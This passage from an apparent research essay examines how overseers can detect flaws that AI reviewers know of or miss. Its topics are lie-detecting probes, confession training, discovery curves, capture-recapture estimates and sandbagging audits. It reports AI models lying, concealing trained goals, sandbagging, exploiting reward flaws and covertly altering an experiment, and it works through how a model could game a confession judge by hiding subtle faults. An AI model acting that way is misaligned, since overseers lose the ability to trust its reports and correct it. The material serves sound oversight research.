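The gap on summaries was positive and stayed about the same size as models grew, so there was no sign that larger models would close it. The comparison also slightly favoured the critic because people checked the critiques. A model could benefit from a low-confidence complaint that turned out to be valid, while the discriminator got no such help. This advantage could hide part of a gap or make it negative, as it was on addition and the reading test.

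Yeadon and colleagues published the nearest recent equivalent in September 2026. They collected 237 solutions to 79 very hard physics questions from three frontier models, without planting any errors. Physicists and language models labelled the first false step in each solution, if there was one, and the lead author settled disagreements. 107 solutions contained an error and 130 did not. Eight models, one of which had also written some of the solutions, then read each solution without the answer key, said whether it contained an error, and, if so, named the first false step.

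On average, the models flagged 62% of the flawed solutions and 34% of the sound ones, but named the correct step in only 26% of the flawed ones. Applying the guessing correction to those averages gives about 42% for recognising that a solution is flawed. Yeadon and colleagues use the same formula to correct for naming the right step by chance, which leaves 20%. So these models could recognise a flawed solution about twice as often as they could identify its first wrong step.

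Some of that difference comes from the labels, since pairs of human annotators in a pilot agreed on the exact step only 43% of the time. On 19 solutions where all the labels agreed, models named the right step 38% of the time. The result can't show whether the gap has grown or shrunk since 2022, because naming a step is a different task from writing a critique, and the models were mostly reading other models' work.

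The gap nearly disappears on some easier kinds of flaw. In Yang and Wang's study, 13 of the 14 models turned down impossible problems a total of 279 times and named the planted flaw in 275 of those replies. Each problem had one flaw that a calculation could expose. Errors in long physics arguments are often harder to pin down, even for physicists. How well a model can explain its suspicions seems to depend heavily on the kind of flaw, so a tester should measure it on the kind of work the model will review.

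### Reading the activations

Researchers call a classifier that reads activations, like the one Gekhman and colleagues used, a probe. To build one, they run the model on statements they know to be true or false and record the list of numbers $x$ that one layer of the model produces. They then fit weights $w$ and a constant $c$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + c)}}$$

is close to 1 for false statements and close to 0 for true ones. To test for flaw 4, a tester could record the activations while the model reads line 40 and compute $p$.

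Probing is the only one of these tests that can avoid prompting the model, because the tester can read the activations before asking anything. It could also work on a model that doesn't report the flaws it knows about. But a high score shows only that the activations contain information that separates flawed lines from sound ones. If trained on many examples of loops that stop early, the probe might learn to spot them from the model's representation of the code, even if the model had not registered them as mistakes. A general-purpose probe for falsehood avoids some of this risk, but the tester could not learn from its score which flaw the model had noticed.

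Probes also do not transfer well between models. Researchers at Apollo Research trained a probe on one set of deceptive and honest statements from Llama 3.3 70B and reported a score of 0.964 on another set, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Wang and colleagues repeated this with Claude Haiku 3.5, using the most similar settings, they got 0.696. Taking the reading only from the last word fragment raised their best score to 0.816. A narrower detector made no mistakes in one of their tests, in which a model gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They built it from an internal feature that responded to correct choices.

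### Lie detectors

Most recent work on probes aims to detect lies, which researchers in this area usually define as statements that the model believes to be false. By that definition, a model that reports flaws 1 to 3 and adds "I know of no others" is lying if it knows about flaw 4. A reliable lie detector could therefore check the reporting requirement even if the tester didn't know where the flaws were, but it wouldn't help check the search requirement.

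Wang and colleagues compared detectors in five settings where Claude models made false statements despite evidence that they knew better. They allowed no training data from these settings, since an overseer usually won't have any. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. The simplest method quoted the conversation back to the same model and asked it to score how likely its reply was to contain a falsehood. It averaged 0.82, and the best method, which first gave the model extra training in honesty, reached 0.88.

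The models generally did not defend their lies when asked about them in a separate context. Wang and colleagues did not try hard to build models that would defend their lies. They also got poor early results with probes and did not pursue them further.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) were stricter about what counts as a lie. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may repeat it by reflex, and neither would count as lying. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

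They therefore trained 13 models of their own and kept only conversations in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked whether some of those beliefs affected other tasks. One model, trained to treat its user as female, denied knowing the user's gender when asked, but chose feminine endings when translating a sentence into French. In tests like this, models of that type acted on their trained belief 60% of the time in one version and 78% in a newer one.

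Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that use activations or the probabilities of the model's words. The Apollo probe reads activations from the reply. The Did-You-Lie probe reads them as the model answers "did you lie in the last message?" The third detector looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards yes on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The table gives median scores, first for models instructed to lie and then for the 13 trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared.

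| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On the trained models, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy is close to chance, but its AUROC is 0.75, so its scores still tend to be higher for lies. Balanced accuracy is low because the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set using ordinary conversations, is wrong for these models. An overseer would have trouble finding the right threshold without confirmed lies.

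A fourth detector, a separate language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. That score is inflated because the researchers had kept only conversations in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, although they may still be useful alongside other auditing tools. *Telling FIBS* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that probes detect sabotage effectively and catch deception that the model never puts into words.

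### False alarms and the problem of establishing belief

A detector can score well on a balanced test and still produce mostly false alarms in use. Most of Wang and colleagues' detectors flagged about 5% of replies to ordinary requests. Suppose an overseer applies such a detector to 10,000 replies, of which 100 contain lies, and it catches 80 of the lies. If it also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest replies, that adds 495 false alarms, so about one flag in seven marks a real lie. The true share could be higher, because Wang and colleagues found errors in some of the flagged ordinary replies. But this also shows that false alarms are hard to measure without a reliable list of the honest replies.

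False alarms also depend on the threshold. The Apollo researchers had reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it reduced the 96% to 73%.

The researchers also have to decide what the model believed before they can label any statement a lie. In two of their settings, Wang and colleagues required the model to answer the same question correctly at least 75% of the time when it had no reason to lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) sampled five answers from the model in its usual role as an assistant and counted something as a belief only if the model stated it consistently. One of several criteria in *Telling FIBS* counts a model as believing a statement if it could not have done well on its training text without absorbing it. Cooney and colleagues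 point out that any such check is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases from lies that some method can already detect.

These checks work better for trivia than for flaws. A model that correctly names the capital of France in a neutral setting almost certainly knew it already. To apply the same check to flaw 5, the tester would have to ask about the loop or calculation that contains it, and the model might notice the flaw only then. The tester would record the flaw as known and the earlier report as a lie, even though the model had never examined that part. Wang and colleagues accept this, because their definition counts a false statement as a lie if the model can generally recognise it as false, even if it didn't do so when making the statement. Even a perfect detector of such lies would overestimate $K$, because it would also count flaws that the model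 recognises only when asked about them.

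## Getting the model to report known flaws

Testing whether a model knows about a particular flaw takes too much work for an overseer to do it for everything the model produces. Training the model to report what it already knows would take less work. In November and December 2025, three groups of researchers published methods that teach a model to admit faults in its own earlier answers or conduct.

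### How confession training works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a self-report, or confession, about its latest answer.

1. The model answers a request. Training rewards the answer for correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
2. A system message, which comes from the developer and not the user, asks for a confession.
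3. The confession lists every instruction, constraint and goal that the answer should have met, including unstated ones. For each, the model states whether the answer met it and gives evidence. It also lists any uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession on whether the list is complete, whether the analysis is accurate, and whether the uncertainties are there.
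5. Training applies this score only to the confession. It never raises or lowers the reward for the answer.

Suppose a model is asked to review the ten-flaw program and notices flaw 4 but lists only flaws 1 to 3. A good review mentions every flaw the reviewer noticed, so to confess honestly, the model has to mark that goal as failed and name flaw 4. If developers then lowered the review's score, the model would do better by leaving flaw 4 out of the confession too. Under the rule in step 5, developers leave the review's score unchanged and score the confession separately.

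*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, in the Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter, reports that OpenAI used confession training 25% of the time and kept those examples separate from the ones that trained the answers. It warns that confessions could become less reliable if developers use them to train away bad behaviour. Such training equally favours models that behave well and models that behave badly without confessing. An overseer can still act on a confession by repairing flaw 4 or throwing out the review, as long as the confession doesn't affect the review's reward.

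The reward model can score a confession without advance information on whether the answer was good. In the follow-up post *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that this lets OpenAI add confession training to ordinary tasks, so the model being trained doesn't learn to confess only in situations that look like safety tests.

### How often the model confessed

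OpenAI tested the model on tasks unlike its training data and designed to bring out bad behaviour, such as inventing facts, breaking instructions and exploiting flaws in the scoring. On average, the model failed to comply and did not confess in 4.4% of all runs, including those in which it did nothing wrong. The share of failures it did not confess is therefore higher and depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be roughly 9% if the model misbehaved in half of the runs, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

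*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, breaks the results down further. In 11 of 12 evaluations, the model confessed to at least half of its failures. Across five tests of hallucination, meaning invented facts, it hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of runs and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, so it confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations. In another 11% of runs it confessed to hallucinations that hadn't happened, and in 42.2% it neither hallucinated nor confessed, so about one in five runs without a hallucination produced a false confession. An overseer who used confessions to find flaws would need to check them for false alarms, as with any critic.

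Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved round of training. They had a judge model sort each confession by how it dealt with the bad behaviour the test was meant to detect. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the behaviour and accept that it had broken an objective, and less likely to say it was unsure whether the behaviour had happened. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well.

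The results were worse on a test of sandbagging. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to avoid the consequences of a high score. A reader of the Barak and colleagues post worried that training might make models better at admitting to exploiting the scoring but less likely to reveal other kinds of misalignment. One of the authors agreed that they needed to study this before deploying confessions, and said that confessions currently reveal a model's actions better than its reasons. Someone investigating sandbagging needs to know those reasons, whereas a programmer can repair flaw 4 without knowing why the model left it out.

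An overseer could also look for known flaws in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In many of Barak and colleagues' comparisons, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the chain of thought. However, some of these tests measured whether something like a hint had influenced the model rather than whether it had done something wrong. Confessions had the practical advantage of still working when the model wrote no reasoning.

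### Fine-tuning on admitted errors

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) taught OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit its errors by training it on 770 example conversations. These came from 385 school-level questions, each used once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. After each answer, the user asks whether it was true, and the model replies honestly. The model was trained to produce both the answers and the honest replies, so it learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

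They then tested it on four much longer tasks, such as tutoring a student or planning a day trip, in which the model also pursued a hidden goal. When asked, the original model never admitted to this goal. The fine-tuned model nearly always did, and it falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of control runs. This raised the F1 score for detecting hidden goals from 0 to 0.98. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model. The training changed what the model reported but had little effect on how successfully it pursued its hidden goals.

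These scores are probably higher than a similar method would achieve on flaws in a program, because the hidden goal was written in text that the model could read back, whereas a model has to recognise a flaw before it can report it. Li and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to goals that a model picks up during training. Fine-tuning also made the model less likely to follow a developer's instruction when it conflicted with a user's, with the rate falling from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues think this probably contributed to the confessions but was not the main cause.

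Two follow-up experiments by Li and colleagues matter to anyone who wants to train a critic this way. In one, the model learned only the admissions, with the wrong answers already supplied, and then revealed no details of its hidden goals on any task. In the other, they chose very hard questions on which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. Most of the improvement in honesty disappeared when the training replies truthfully said this answer was wrong, but much of it came back when the replies matched the model's mistaken belief.

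Suppose a tester plants flaw 5 and trains a critic to admit that its review missed the flaw, although the critic never noticed it. The admission is true, but it contradicts what the critic believes. If Li and colleagues' result carries over to critics, training on such admissions would do little to make the critic more honest. The tester should train the critic only on flaws it recognises, but identifying those flaws involves all the difficulties of estimating $K$.

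The Anthropic study by Wang and colleagues, which also compared lie detectors, used a wider range of honesty training. Half of the examples in their main training mixture had a model admit to having been given deceptive instructions, and the other half had it admit to an earlier lie. In one example, an assistant tells a driver that a grinding noise from the brakes is normal. When the driver asks whether that was honest safety advice, the assistant admits it played down a serious problem.

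This training raised the average rate of honest replies from 27% to 52% across five test settings, none of which appeared in the training data. Adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on unrelated material such as code and web text had a clearly smaller effect, so Wang and colleagues could rule out extra training of any kind as the explanation for the increase.

The best combination of training and prompting reached roughly 80% or more in three settings, but did much worse on a model that concealed a goal it had learned in training. On that model, honesty training alone reached 36% and prompting alone 10%. Asking the same question four times with an honesty prompt produced at least one honest reply about as often as the best method did in a single attempt. Repeating the question takes little effort, but the overseer needs a way to tell which replies are honest.

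| Study | Model | What the researchers measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Thinking | runs with a failure and no confession | – | 4.4% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | F1 for detecting a hidden goal | 0 | 0.98 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | details of the goal recovered | 0% | 28–100% |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude models | honest replies | 27% | 52%, or 65% with a prompt |

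### Whether the honesty carries over

None of these studies trained a model to report flaws in a program, so a designer has to ask how far the honesty spreads beyond the training examples. It seems to spread when the training corrects answers that would otherwise be dishonest. Li and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. GPT-4.1 could already say correctly, 99% of the time, whether a supplied answer was true, so training it only on admissions had almost nothing to correct. Training it to give false answers, with no admissions, lowered that figure to 72%. The full method therefore created some dishonesty and corrected it, and the correction carried over to hidden goals. In Wang and colleagues' study, honesty training reduced lying even in models separately trained to lie about unrelated matters.

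OpenAI's results provide less evidence about dishonest models, because its tests encouraged the model to behave badly in its answers but not to lie about it in its confessions. Almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. OpenAI's researchers then examined the model from before confession training and found no deliberate omissions in its confessions either. Training may therefore have made the confessions more thorough without making the model more honest, which would also explain why so many "unsure" reports became definite admissions.

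A more thorough report is still useful, and it might well reveal flaw 4 if the model had noticed the flaw but not bothered to mention it. But the results don't show that confession training would work on a model that was deliberately concealing flaw 4. To find out, researchers would have to start with a model that gives dishonest confessions and see whether the training corrects them.

OpenAI hopes that a confession trained only for honesty will stay honest even when the model's answer isn't. Wang and colleagues tried something similar, a specially marked "honest-only" mode, but it did no better than general honesty training. The models sometimes lied in that mode, and training it to be honest also made their ordinary answers more honest, so the training doesn't seem to have separated the two modes. Confession training instead uses reinforcement learning on a more capable model and could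 succeed where this attempt failed, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

### Whether honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward

A model that can exploit flaws in the reward for its answers might also exploit flaws in the reward for its confessions. Barak and colleagues accept that the confession judge can be fooled, but they argue that honesty will usually be the easier way to score well.

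Let $u$ be the chance that the judge understands and accepts an honest admission, and let $c$ be the chance that the judge catches a false claim that nothing went wrong. If an accepted confession earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, honesty pays when

$$u > 1 - c.$$

In Barak and colleagues' example, a model facing a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests with a real solution and a 50% chance of fooling the reward model. Training on the answer's reward therefore favours fooling it. Suppose a false confession also has a 50% chance of success. The model knows what it did and can point to the line that exploits the tests, so the judge only has to check one claim. If the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average than a false one.

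The researchers tested this by training a model with a weak judge that was bad at counting. The tasks required sentences of exact lengths, and the model learned to win points by labelling sentences with the wrong word counts. The judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers during training. Yet the confessions, scored by the same judge, became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures. The researchers did not repeat this training without the confession reward, so it isn't clear how honest the confessions would have been anyway. A wrong word count is also easy to confirm once someone points it out, because the judge only has to recount one sentence.

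A reader of the post objected that the argument fails when the fault is hard for a human to notice. Checking a model's report that "this is fine" is as hard as checking the original answer. A model could then do well by reporting only the flaws a human would have noticed, like the human simulator in Christiano and colleagues' vault example. It might report a confusing variable name as the worst problem in the program.

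A later comment, apparently by the same reader, put numbers on the objection. Suppose the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing some subtle tampering and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation of it. Admitting it earns 0.95 on average and staying silent earns 0.999, so silence pays. The commenter suggested a bonus for the most serious fault that a model accurately confesses. If the judge has to understand the admission before paying a bonus $B$, honesty pays when

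$$u(1+B) > 1-c.$$

With these figures, a bonus of just over 5% of the ordinary reward is enough. For a fault the judge would understand only 20% of the time, the bonus has to be about four times the ordinary reward. A bonus that large would also encourage exaggerated confessions, so the judge would have to be good at rejecting them.

One of the authors replied that a model can rarely predict with certainty what the judge will miss, so confessing is safer. OpenAI was also exploring judges with more computing time than the model they judge, and heavy penalties for leaving tampering or judgement calls out of a confession. On the commenter's figures, a penalty alone would have to be about 49 times the ordinary reward to make silence worse than confessing. Giving the judge more computing time looks more practical, since raising its chance of detecting the tampering from 0.1% to just over 5% would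 have the same effect.

Another reader suggested building tasks with subtle ways to cheat that the developers know about, then rewarding the model for admitting when it cheats. This works like planting flaws, and the judge doesn't have to discover the cheating. It relies on the model being equally honest about cheats that nobody planted, and a capable model might recognise the planted ones as tests.

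The commenter and the author disagree less than the objection suggests. The commenter expects confession training to work on blatant exploits and current models, and doubts it mainly for far more capable systems and for sandbagging on tasks without a clear right answer. The author agrees that models may get better at telling when they are in training, but thinks honest confession could become a reflex that they can't easily suppress. The word-counting experiment supports confession training for faults that are easy to check once someone has named them. Flaw 4 is one of these, because anyone can run the loop and count the rows, but a subtle error in the program's overall design might not be easy to check even after someone names it.

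### Reading a clean report

Even a perfect confession covers only flaws 1 to 4, not flaws 5 to 8, which a search would have found. One reader of Barak and colleagues' post suggested asking for a second confession of anything missing from the first, then a third, and so on. That might bring out flaw 4 if the model had omitted it, but it would reveal flaws 5 to 8 only if the repeated questions prompted the model to look again.

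A reader who sees "no other flaws known" can't tell whether the model looked and found nothing or never looked. Barak and colleagues sorted confessions with a scheme that distinguishes a denial from silence, but they counted both as good when nothing had gone wrong. Although that is reasonable for measuring false confessions, a reward that worked the same way would give a model as much credit for leaving an item unchecked as for checking it and finding no flaw.

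The designer can ask for a record of what the model checked. Suppose flaws 1 to 4 are in the program's printing module, flaws 5 to 8 in payments, flaw 9 in login and flaw 10 in the code that controls a device. The model read everything once and tested only the login module, so an honest record might look like this:

| Module | What the model did | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | read once, no tests | four flaws |
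| Payments | read once, no tests | nothing |
| Login | read once, ran 12 tests | nothing |
| Device control | read once, could not test without the device | nothing |

Flaws 5 to 8 are still missing, but the overseer can now see that nobody has tested the payments code and can order a proper search there. She also knows that the device code needs an engineer with the hardware.

A record like this is easier to verify than a claim that the program is fine. If the record lists 12 tests on the login module, she can look for them in the log kept by the computer that ran them. A log written by the model wouldn't be enough, because it would be another self-report. Reading leaves no comparable trace, so she has to trust the entry "read once" or ask for specific evidence, such as a short account of what each function does.

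The designer can also make the search for flaws an explicit instruction, so that the model must confess if it doesn't carry it out. In OpenAI's confessions, the model assesses its answer against every instruction it should have followed. If the request says "run at least ten tests on every module" and the model skips the payments module, it has broken an instruction and knows that it skipped the module. It can therefore confess that it didn't look where flaws 5 to 8 are, even if it has never noticed them.

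Specific questions are likely to work better than a general invitation to confess. Li and colleagues got the most information by starting with a multiple-choice question and then asking open ones, and an open question about the secret goal drew more denials. In a case of covert sabotage that Anthropic found in its transcripts, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro altered an experiment and disclosed the change only when someone asked it directly to vouch for the work. A form with the question "Did you test the payments module, and with what inputs?" leaves less room for a truthful but uninformative reply. But Barak and colleagues point out that a model might answer every question on the form honestly and not mention a problem nobody thought to ask about.

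The record is also better evidence of where the model looked than of how hard it looked. If twelve tests on the login module pass, the model may have searched earnestly and missed flaw 9, or it may have run twelve nearly identical tests that had no chance of finding it. The overseer can read the test inputs to rule out obvious repetition, but needs some estimate of what the model could find when it tries to judge whether a better search would have found the flaw.

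## Estimating what the model could find if it searched

An overseer who learns that nobody has tested the payments module can order a search there, but she has to decide how many runs it should have. If one run finds a flaw with probability $p$, then $k$ independent runs find it with probability $1 - (1 - p)^k$. For flaw 8, with $p = 0.02$, 50 runs have a 64% chance of finding it and 200 runs have a 98% chance. For flaw 9, with $p = 0.005$, the chances are 22% and 63%. If a flaw counts as findable when the search has at least an even chance of finding it, flaw 9 is findable with 200 runs but not with 50.

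### How finds grow with the budget

The overseer doesn't know $p$ in advance, but she can run the search many times and plot how many different flaws the search has found after one run, two runs, five runs and so on. This plot is called a discovery curve.

Mathematics is an unusually clean example because a computer can check whether a discovery is real. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a test of AI models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied, all unsolved that August. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the test, in which models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Disproving a conjecture amounts to finding a flaw in it.

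Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other four models settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, which raised its total to five.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
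| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Refuting Conjecture 1, which dates from 1931, cost at least $405. An overseer who stopped at $300 would have recorded no flaw in it. The extra attempts also varied the agent's set-up, so the larger budget may not be the only reason the conjecture was refuted.

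These results also show that putting an average success rate into the formula overstates what more runs will find when some flaws are easy to find and others nearly impossible. Astra settled 2 of 68 conjectures in the first round, or 2.9%. With $p = 0.029$, the formula predicts that 50 attempts at each conjecture would settle more than three-quarters of them. But Astra settled conjectures 74 and 126 every time, while 172 attempts at 56 others all failed. The overseer therefore needs a separate $p$ for each flaw or a measured curve.

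A few failures rule out very little. If a model fails in all of $n$ attempts, its success rate could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ at the usual 95% confidence level. That is 45% after five failures, 6% after 50 and 2% after 150. Astra had completed only two to five attempts at each of those 56 conjectures. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. Another solver or a longer search could therefore settle at least 12 conjectures that Astra hadn't.

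UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that the success rate on computer security tasks rose by about the same amount each time testers doubled the budget of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after testers raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. At that rate, another 25 percentage points would take more than a billion tokens. The institute notes that results from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, suggest this pattern may not hold for all software engineering tasks.

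More computation can also find nothing new. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes testing a fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see what breaks, on 22 Java projects with 54 security flaws. The fuzzer exploited eight flaws with 3 processor cores and 12 hours per target, and also eight with 50 cores and 24 hours. Repeating a search won't help if the method has no chance of reaching the flaw ($p = 0$).

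How the model uses its budget also matters. The PentesterLab newsletter of 13 July 2026 relays a test on a real security flaw that was not yet public. One autonomous agent missed it after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. A model running on local hardware found the flaw every time when a simple program took the model through the code file by file, using 120 million tokens. Almost every model recognised the flaw once it reached the right file. This is a second-hand account of a single flaw, but it suggests that a search budget should state which files the model must cover.

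Separate runs can find more flaws between them because they take different routes through the code. According to the PentesterLab newsletter of 23 August 2026, the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed flaws, and combining the three runs substantially improved coverage for most of the models.

To decide when to stop, the security company Irregular, which worked with UK AISI, suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure should fall at first as longer runs begin to succeed, then rise as more money goes into runs that have already gone wrong. Epoch AI's first round cost about $10,000 per conjecture settled. Across all attempts, the figure was about $44,000, partly because Astra kept repeating conjectures it had already settled. The budget with the lowest cost per success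 suits a company that wants to find many bugs cheaply. It is less suitable for a safety check, because the rare flaws that make the figure rise may be the ones that matter.

### Planted flaws

A tester can directly measure the model's recall, the share of flaws it finds, by planting flaws. If the tester plants 20 flaws and the model finds 14 of them with a budget of 50 runs, its recall at that budget is 70%.

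She can use this to estimate how many natural flaws remain. Suppose the same search also finds 21 flaws that she didn't plant. If the model is equally good at finding both kinds, the program had about $21/0.7 = 30$ natural flaws, and the search missed about nine. With only 20 planted flaws, though, the true recall could plausibly be from 48% to 85%, which puts the total between about 25 and 44.

The assumption that planted and natural flaws are equally easy to find is often wrong. A planted flaw tends to be a small change in one place, made by somebody who had to think of it first. Natural flaws in a finished program are those its programmer and tests failed to catch, so they are likely to be harder to find. If the model's recall on natural flaws is really 40%, the 21 it found came from a total of about 52.

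A tester can check for this by using flaws from several sources. Team Atlanta's collection had 19 publicly recorded flaws from real software, 20 from a competition and 15 that the team inserted by copying real-world patterns. If a model finds most of the inserted flaws and few of the recorded ones, the tester should not rely on its recall for the inserted flaws. The opposite result is harder to interpret, because the model's training data may have included descriptions of the recorded flaws.

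### Two independent reviewers

The second method doesn't require planting anything. Suppose reviewer A finds 24 real flaws, reviewer B finds 18, and 12 of these are the same. B found half of A's flaws. If B also finds half of all the flaws in the program, then B's 18 are half of the total, so there are 36. In general,

$$\hat N = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{m},$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers each reviewer found and $m$ is the number they have in common. Together the two reviewers found $24 + 18 - 12 = 30$ different flaws, which leaves an estimated six. Ecologists use the same formula, called the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, to count fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

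The estimate assumes that B is no more likely to find a flaw if A has found it. In practice, some flaws are easier for everyone to find. Suppose a program has 60 flaws, and each reviewer finds 70% of the 30 easy ones and 10% of the 30 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 24 flaws, and they have about 15 in common. The formula gives $24 \times 24 / 15$, or about 38. Between them the reviewers have found 33, so they would expect about five more, but 27 remain.

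If $a$ and $b$ are the reviewers' average recall and $c$ is the covariance, which measures how far they tend to find the same flaws, the estimate comes out at roughly

$$N \times \frac{ab}{ab + c}.$$

Shared blind spots make $c$ positive and the estimate too low. In the example, $a = b = 0.4$ and $c = 0.09$, so the estimate is only 64% of the true number of flaws. The error is worst when the reviewers are copies of one model. If two copies each read the ten-flaw program once and both report flaws 1 to 4, the estimate is $4 \times 4 / 4 = 4$, which implies that nothing is left to find, although six flaws remain.

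If two reviewers specialise in different parts of the program, they find few of the same flaws, and the estimate comes out too high instead. The same happens if the tester doesn't notice that two differently worded reports describe one flaw. She also has to remove false alarms before applying the formula.

The tester can use planted flaws to check whether the reviewers tend to miss the same things. If A and B each miss 10 of 20 planted flaws, and their misses are independent, they should have about five misses in common. If they have nine in common, the tester should treat the two-reviewer estimate as a minimum and look for a less similar reviewer.

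### The FindTheFlaws datasets

Planting good flaws takes expert time, so researchers have begun to publish collections. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) provides five datasets of long worked solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or marked up to show the errors. Four cover medicine, graduate-level science, theorem-based problems and programming, and the fifth covers law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban.

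Models made all the errors in the medical set while answering exam questions chosen for their difficulty. Experts wrote the flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions. For some other problems, models inserted errors on request, and experts reviewed the results and sometimes rewrote them.

Recchia and colleagues asked eight models whether each solution was flawed and, if so, what the error was. Another model decided whether each answer matched the expert's description of the error. The table gives the share of flawed solutions in which the best model correctly identified the error.

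| Material | Best model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 80% | 34%, a single clinician |
| Graduate science solutions | 69% | 79%, the model o3 when also given the correct solution |
| Theorem-based maths and science problems | 87% | 91%, o3 when also given the correct solution |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 77% | 60%, human experts |
| Such arguments with the right verdict but wrong reasons | 40% | 26%, human experts |

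Even when o3 was given the correct solution beside the flawed one, it agreed with the experts about the first error in only 79% of the science solutions. Part of the best model's shortfall on that set may therefore come from ambiguity about where an error begins. The last row is more worrying for anyone using AI reviewers, because models were much worse at finding bad reasoning when it led to a correct verdict. The people who tried were also much worse at finding it in those cases.

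These scores also measure recall after only one run per model. That is the start of a discovery curve, and 50 runs could find many more errors. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the best of them already matched or beat the human comparison on most of the sets. A tester using current models would therefore probably need harder material, such as the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected. Recchia and colleagues also warn that errors made for a dataset may differ from those made by a model trying to deceive its judge.

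### Auditing models that may be holding back

Every estimate so far assumes that the model is trying to find flaws. A reviewer that sandbags by ignoring the payments module lowers its own discovery curve, and two reviewers that both do this miss the same flaws.

UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic tested how well auditors can detect this by running a contest between two teams of three or four people, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. The red team could restore those two models' full performance, so the organisers knew which models were underperforming and by how much. The other three were honest, though two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. A blue team of auditors had to say which models were sandbagging, and on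 which tests. They could compare each model with a small one they knew to be honest.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows how confident they were that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
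|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbagging on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | honest | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, so they did worse than coin tosses would on average. They may have exaggerated their confidence, because to win they had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and no more than 50% to each honest model. Still, after phase one they wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy.

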